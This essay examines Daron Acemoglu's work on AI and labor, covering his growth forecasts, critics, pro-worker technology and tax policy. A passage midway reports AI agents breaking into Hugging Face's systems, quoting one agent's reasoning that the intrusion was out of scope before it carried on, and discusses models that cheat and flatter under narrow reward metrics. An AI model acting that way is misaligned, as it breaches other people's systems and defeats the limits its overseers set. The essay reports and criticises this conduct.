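In August 2026 *The Economist* attacked Acemoglu under the headline "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". *Extraordinary Machine* (Mindel, 2026) separates the attack on his work on institutions from the attack on his work on AI. According to Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy*, *The Economist* finds him too pessimistic about AI and too vague. Jacobin attributes the hostility to his support for the working class. The Swiss journalist Knuchel (2026), in *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*,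 suspects that his views on AI and liberalism are the cause, but neither motive would make the criticism wrong.

The forecasts can be criticized for relying partly on research from 2023. In his slides of May 2026, Acemoglu still cites studies from that year for the gains to programmers, writers, consultants and customer-service staff. He concedes in the slides that savings are probably larger now, and in the *Humanist Review* essay that models have advanced much faster than he expected.

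The Remote Labor Index shows how much faster AI has improved than Acemoglu expected. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Many of these projects are well beyond the simple office tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to master by the end of the decade. The latest score also counts against his suggestion in July that AI's impressive results are confined to laboratory conditions.

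Unlike most jobs, freelance projects come with a written brief and a finished product to deliver, and agents still fail on more than half of them. The index also measures only what AI can do, while half of Acemoglu's calculation concerns how quickly firms will use it. But his result is very sensitive to both. If AI could do 40% of work, firms automated half of that, and each task became 30% cheaper, the same formula would give a productivity gain of 6% instead of 0.7%. These numbers are illustrative, but none of them looks absurd now.

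Slow adoption is therefore the stronger part of his case. New York and London had central power stations by the early 1880s, yet only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. His critic Joshua Gans agrees in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that electricity took decades to bring its benefits because whole systems had to change around it.

Acemoglu adds an example from his own life. In 1997, with repetitive strain injuries in both arms, he began dictating to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already about 95% accurate. He expected rapid progress, but says that speech recognition on PCs is now only slightly better than it was in 2000. The company that bought Dragon in 2000 went bankrupt within months, and later owners turned toward medical and business customers. Dragon's history reflects corporate bad luck as much as a general lesson about technology, whereas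 AI has several rich companies competing to sell it.

Acemoglu also makes an argument that doesn't depend on dates. He thinks human and artificial intelligence are more likely to complement each other than to replace each other, because people learn from a few examples, by experiment and from one another, while AI models find patterns in enormous amounts of data. That conclusion doesn't follow from the difference alone. Tractors replaced horses despite being very unlike them, and in Acemoglu's own task model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply, however the machine does it.

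"Ideology" is a fair word for the belief that AGI is the natural or only possible goal of AI research. Companies chose that goal, and a high benchmark score doesn't show that they should have. The word is much less useful as an answer to the forecast, because a belief held for ideological reasons can still turn out to be right.

### Signing "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, the same month as the *Humanist Review* essay, a group of economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Silicon Canals reports that Acemoglu and Johnson are both on the public list. Acemoglu had been predicting slow and modest effects, so his signature could look like a change of mind.

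The statement's wording allows for both positions. In the text quoted by Forbes (2026), AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. The statement gives no estimate of how likely these outcomes are. Its last sentence, which MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes in full, calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

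In his comment for the launch, Acemoglu welcomed the call to "redirect AI", which he and Johnson had been making since their book. Two weeks later he was again arguing in *The Atlantic* against excessive automation. His recommendations had not changed, but he had signed a warning that the transformation could be fast. That is hard to reconcile with how confidently he stated that month that AI's effects will appear only slowly. In the *Nature* essay he says he signed to draw attention to the unprecedented consequences of replacing human labor on such a scale.

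### Who should choose instead?

If a few people's beliefs steer AI, Acemoglu and Johnson need to explain whose beliefs should steer it. *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, accuses them of assuming that ordinary people want "whatever progressive intellectuals want them to want". Acemoglu and Johnson criticize technology leaders for thinking that most people don't know what is good for them, but they also describe the public as easily manipulated. They praise Airbnb and condemn Kronos, software that schedules employees' shifts in real time, without explaining how developers could have known to build one and not the other.

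The review also calls it odd to say that Silicon Valley has mesmerized journalists, politicians and intellectuals during a widespread backlash against it. This criticism is fair, and Acemoglu himself reports that 52% of Americans worry about what AI will do to their jobs. But AI companies can go on without the public's agreement as long as investors, engineers and business customers share their vision. De Lesseps needed the savings of 100,000 ordinary people, while an AI company can raise more from a handful of funds, so public doubt restrains it less.

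The magazine *Reason* would leave the direction of technology to decentralized innovation. Buyers and inventors would then decide, and a clerk whose employer buys a new system would have no say in the purchase. Acemoglu would give that clerk a say through democratic institutions. In a series of Twitter questions collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he argued that people cannot consistently claim both that AI will change every part of life and that experts should decide its direction. He considered the replies that politics is too polarized, that citizens understand too little, that competition disciplines the laboratories, and that today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found much of this unconvincing and noted that large challenges sometimes bring divided societies together.

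Democratic choice does not guarantee the outcome Acemoglu wants, because voters might prefer cheaper services to protecting office jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson would then have to decide whether they care more about the public's right to choose or about technology that helps workers. Reason's accusation is strongest if they choose the technology.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu asks whose objectives an "aligned" AI is supposed to serve, since AI leaders and American workers want different things. He wrote it after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the break-in was outside its intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

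Acemoglu sees AI models' cheating and flattery as signs of "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. Models learn this behavior because developers reward them for narrow measures such as user approval or completed tasks. He suspects that repeatedly retraining a whole model for particular tasks also damages its general behavior in ways nobody can foresee, though he admits this is hard to know. He recommends measures that are harder to game and models confined to well-defined fields such as legal work.

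Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, agrees that people always choose what a model is rewarded for, and that their preferences reach everyone who uses it. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its AI without a public convention. But he thinks a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is the traditional worry in AI safety. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports him, since the agents needed considerable skill to do the wrong thing.

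Gans's main objection is that confining AI to approved uses would limit experiments and leave discovery to a few organizations. Under such a rule, he says, most people would never have used AI. He would rather let people try things and deal with the harm afterwards, as societies do with human faults. He acknowledges an interest, because his own start-up might not have survived strict limits. Dealing with harm afterwards is reasonable for a bad tutoring app, which a school can stop using, but less so when an agent breaks into other companies' computers or a worker's occupation disappears before anyone has measured the damage.

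## Machine usefulness and how it might be achieved

Acemoglu and Johnson's alternative to AGI is machine usefulness, which means judging a machine by what people can do with it. Acemoglu's usual example is the calculator. It has no intelligence, he wrote in IFOW's *Reframing AI* (2023), but it saves time on arithmetic and frees its user for more sophisticated work. He wants machines to help gardeners, carpenters, electricians and tailors in a similar way, and he thinks nobody should try to automate their jobs fully. A useful machine may also be intelligent. In a lecture covered by MIT News' *Who will benefit from AI?*, he objected only to pursuing intelligence for its own sake.

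Acemoglu and Johnson name three forerunners of machine usefulness. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The engineer Douglas Engelbart presented the computer mouse in 1968. Licklider hoped for a partnership between people and computers.

A machine can be useful by helping people do their present work better or by creating new tasks for them. It can give better information to people who make decisions, as the internet did, in Acemoglu and Johnson's view, before advertising came to dominate it. It can also be a platform that connects people with different needs and skills. Acemoglu and Johnson's examples of such platforms include Airbnb and M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-payment service.

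One difficulty with the idea of machine usefulness is that whether a machine is useful depends on which worker is considered. Before electronic machines, offices and observatories employed people, known as computers, to do arithmetic. The calculator helped engineers who needed the answers but eliminated the jobs of the people who used to work them out.

### Mobile phones on the Kerala coast

Acemoglu and Johnson's best-measured example comes from fishing. In *The Digital Provide*, the economist Robert Jensen (2007) studied beach markets in Kerala, in southern India, as mobile phones arrived. Until then, fishermen at sea couldn't find out prices along the coast, and most markets closed at 8 a.m., so a boat could usually visit only one. On January 14, 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch. At two markets within 15 kilometers, where sardines cost nearly 10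 rupees a kilogram, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish. An average boat landing at Badagara gave up as much as 3,400 rupees, or more than $90.

Phone companies extended their service along the coast in stages between 1997 and 2001, which let Jensen compare markets before and after it arrived. Fishermen began to call several buyers before deciding where to land. The typical variation in price between markets fell from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less. Fishermen stopped wasting fish, where before they had wasted 5–8% of the daily catch. Their profits rose by 8% while consumers paid 4% less. Both sides could gain because people now ate fish that had previously gone back into the sea.

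Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, returned to the region and conducted 80 interviews. They found no reason to reject Jensen's main result but explained why it held there. Cooperatives and government-run societies had invested in boats and equipment and organized auctions, which weakened the power a few buyers once had over fishers. A fisher who owes money to one buyer and must sell to that buyer gains little from knowing the price at the next beach.

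This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view that workers need some power before a good technology will benefit them. The study gives less support to their case for redirecting innovation, because phone companies had not designed their product for fishermen and no policy had steered them toward doing so.

### From machine usefulness to pro-worker AI

In February 2026 Acemoglu and Johnson, now writing with the labor economist David Autor, proposed the stricter idea of pro-worker technologies, which they define as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns high pay only if the work requires it and few people have it. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three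 days, while learning to be a controller takes years.

Three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the US was $79,000 in 2024, show how much the design of a tool can matter:

- **The Aviation Maintenance Automator** uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct an untrained worker step by step. Airlines no longer need certified mechanics, so pay falls even if they hire more people.
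- **The AMT Assistant** (AMT stands for the mechanics' job title) studies a mechanic's photographs and readings, suggests tests, and fills in the paperwork. Mechanics can attempt harder repairs, but novices can also take on work that airlines used to reserve for veterans.
- **AMT Liftoff** trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that job yet, so the newcomers take no one's work.

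Behind these examples is a classification of technology into five types, all of which raise output per hour:

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their present tasks better | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
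| Automation: machines take over tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers do experts' tasks | Device that reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Up for newcomers, possibly down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: people do work that did not exist | Fiber-optic networks that need specialist installers | Up | Up | Yes |

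A better tool may not raise workers' pay if it lowers the price of their work. If electricians install twice as much cable in an hour but the price of installation falls by more than half, they earn less per hour than before.

The test has become much narrower since 2023. Only technology that creates new tasks now counts as unambiguously pro-worker. Acemoglu's calculator would be labor-augmenting at best, and so would the phones in Kerala, since fishermen already sold fish without them. The narrower test fits the task model, in which new tasks restore labor's share of income, but few real tools can pass it. Even the Assistant combines new tasks with expertise-leveling. Acemoglu and colleagues call Liftoff an unusual case and admit that its trainees will one day resent a better version that trains their competitors faster.

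Ride-hailing apps created the same conflict in a real occupation. Drivers no longer needed to know the streets or own a taxi medallion, and far more people became drivers. Between 2000 and 2018, the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count the apps as pro-worker, though they acknowledge that millions of newcomers preferred this work to their alternatives.

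They expect AI to succeed more often as a partner than as a replacement. A machine that acts alone has to be almost flawless, whereas a stethoscope can help a doctor even though it can't make a diagnosis by itself. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. The Assistant also learns from a large set of repairs recorded by experienced mechanics, and an airline would need much the same records to build the Automator.

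### What the tools in use have achieved

Schneider Electric, a multinational supplier of electrical equipment, has built an AI assistant for electricians and engineers. Engineers with graduate degrees used to read through sensor data and help requests, write maintenance reports and translate them for clients. The AI now drafts and translates the reports, and the engineers correct them. Each report reportedly takes half as long as before, a figure that seems to come from the company. Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on wages, but they expect demand for electricians and engineers to rise because the tool lets these workers take on harder assignments. They interpret those assignments as new tasks. However, halving the time for an old task is labor-augmenting, which by their own account could raise or lower pay.

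The evidence is better for food couriers in China, who often have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. In 2024 one delivery platform added a voice chatbot that turns a deaf courier's text into speech and the customer's reply into text. In *Empowering Inclusive Work*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) compared changes in the performance of deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers with changes in other couriers' performance over the same period. Before the chatbot, the deaf couriers were slower and got worse ratings, although they worked longer hours and were less likely to quit. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot made them faster and more productive. According to the Chinese news site City News Service, deaf couriers went from taking 27 seconds longer than others at the delivery stage to taking 16.7 seconds longer.

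Acemoglu and colleagues call this a straightforward case of pro-worker AI, because the couriers' other skills became more valuable once they could speak to customers. The tool is a good one, but by the strict test it belongs with the ambiguous technologies, because it created no new task and made deaf couriers stronger competitors for orders that hearing couriers might have taken. Faster work also raises pay only if the platform doesn't respond by cutting its rate per delivery.

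A third tool, Empowerment Companion, came from a start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It reads cleaners' work orders, reminds them of each task, and shows them how to do things like remove a stubborn grease stain. It also uses computer vision to check whether they have finished the job. Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, probably uses similar technology. Acemoglu and colleagues say the two differ in intention, because Companion's designers wanted to give workers more autonomy, whereas Amazon apparently wanted central control.

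They report no measured results for Companion and say they cannot tell whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the tool the way Amazon uses Flex. If intention makes the difference, nobody can certify a tool as pro-worker by examining the software, because a new manager could use the same software to supervise the cleaner it was meant to help.

Their two remaining examples are also mostly unproven. By June 2024 almost 80% of American patent examiners had used at least one AI search feature, but Acemoglu and colleagues only tentatively call these tools pro-worker, since examiners may just do the same job faster. The teaching assistant they describe does not exist yet, but they are helping to develop it and plan to evaluate it in India first.

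### How to change direction

In their 2022 lecture, Acemoglu and Johnson took their strategy from the American Progressive Era, the period of reform around 1900. They argued that reformers should offer a different account of what technology is for, organize people who can stand up to the companies, and then press for specific policies. Their precedent is the growth of renewable energy, in which environmental campaigners changed many people's views of fossil fuels, and governments under public pressure subsidized wind and solar power before either could compete on price. Costs fell as manufacturers gained experience.

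The renewable energy precedent shows that governments and social movements can redirect an industry. Redirecting AI would be harder in one respect, because an official can easily tell a solar panel from a coal plant and measure what each emits, but would struggle to tell Empowerment Companion from Amazon Flex.

In 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues proposed nine policy directions, which fall into three groups. The first relies on public money and expertise. Governments would use their influence in health care and education to favor AI that supports staff, hire AI specialists to advise agencies, fund research on how people and AI work together, and run prize contests in which weak projects fail. The second would change what is profitable, by taxing labor and machines more evenly and by enforcing antitrust law so that start-ups don't have to build what the largest companies want to buy. The third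 would give workers more say over AI at work, legal rights when companies train AI on their expertise, and looser licensing rules so that they can do more kinds of work.

Governments have the most leverage through public purchasing. In 2023 government insurance programs paid for 43% of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and public funds cover 92% of spending on schools. After a 2009 law introduced payments for hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalties for those that didn't, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in under a decade. Public money can evidently spread a technology quickly, but it is harder to choose one that makes nurses more valuable.

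The proposals for workers also conflict. Legal rights over training data would help experts keep their knowledge scarce, whereas looser occupational licensing would let a nurse practitioner with good AI tools compete with doctors.

### The tax gap between workers and machines

The tax proposal has the most detailed evidence behind it. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates the effective tax on labor at 25.5–33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s, and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall from 20% to 10% came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of their investments sooner.

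Taxing labor more heavily than machines can, like a rent, make wasteful automation profitable. Suppose a worker is willing to do a job for $75 after tax, and taxes raise the employer's cost to $100. A lightly taxed machine that does the job for $90 saves the firm $10, but it replaces labor worth only $75.

In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Adopting them would raise employment by 4% and labor's share of income by 0.8 percentage points, though the welfare gain would equal less than 0.4% of consumption. If that is politically impossible, they suggest a tax of about 10% on barely profitable automation, which would raise employment by 1.1%.

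Two economists criticized these results in comments published with *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*. Lawrence Katz doubted that tax officials could identify so-so automation. He wrote that self-driving trucks might look like an example but then make transport so cheap that new markets and local haulage jobs appear. Eric Zwick questioned the assumption that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labor. Other research has found a response roughly ten times as large, and the best tax on capital is lower when its supply responds more. Katz's objection applies mainly to a special automation tax, which looks impractical. Zwick's objection makes the ideal rates very uncertain but does not affect the gap between taxes on capital and labor.

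Congress has since moved the other way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the 2025 tax act cut the effective tax rate on new corporate investment from 10.8% to 3.3% for equipment and from 20.2% to 1.8% for off-the-shelf software. The act permanently allows firms to deduct the full cost of these investments immediately. These figures use a different method from the earlier series, so the two are not directly comparable.

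The same estimates show that a corporation's investment in its workers' skills also faces a rate of 1.8%, which complicates Acemoglu's complaint that the tax system discourages training. The disadvantage comes later, because the trained employee draws a taxed wage every year and the software doesn't. The Congressional Research Service expects the act's faster deductions to raise business investment by only about 1.4%, which suggests that narrowing the gap would change firms' choices modestly.

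### Gans's objections

Gans also wants income to be distributed more equally but doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. He sees a paradox in defining pro-worker technology as technology that both expands abilities and makes those abilities more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability tends to lower its price.

The paradox is only apparent, because the price of expertise also depends on demand. Spacecraft mechanics can increase in number and still earn more if launches increase faster. Gans's comparison with education is harder to answer. Literate people did very well when few others could read and write, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Schooling levels expertise, so its effect on workers is ambiguous by the test of 2026, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers.

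Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that a technology can fail their definition and still be desirable, and they support looser licensing even though it would cost some doctors money. Their classification then remains consistent, but "pro-worker" becomes a poor guide to policy. A government that applied the label strictly would favor a tool for a few hundred spacecraft mechanics over one that let a hundred thousand nurses do more of what doctors do.

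Gans also argues that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do to workers. The proposed teaching assistant might let teachers do more sophisticated work, as its developers hope, or it might let less skilled people teach well enough to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues are equally unsure about Empowerment Companion. Some of their policies, such as equal taxes on labor and capital and antitrust enforcement, require no forecast for any particular product, but public purchasing and research grants do. For these, governments could run trials that track pay and staffing as well as output, and buy widely only the products that pass.

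His last objection is that economists should start from something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels. He calls the nine proposals a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to any such failure. That is too harsh, because some of them address specific distortions, such as uneven taxes and the unpaid use of workers' expertise to train their replacements, and antitrust enforcement responds to the dominance of a few firms. Prize contests and government AI expertise have a much looser connection to any market failure.

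Acemoglu and colleagues have little evidence of how large the failure is. They call their view that firms neglect pro-worker AI an informal assessment, and they say that no authoritative estimates exist. They do have evidence that managers automate well-paid jobs to capture the workers' rents, but none of the nine proposals directly addresses this. Unless workers also gain a say in which machines the firm buys, giving them more bargaining power could make the problem worse, because higher rents give managers more reason to automate.
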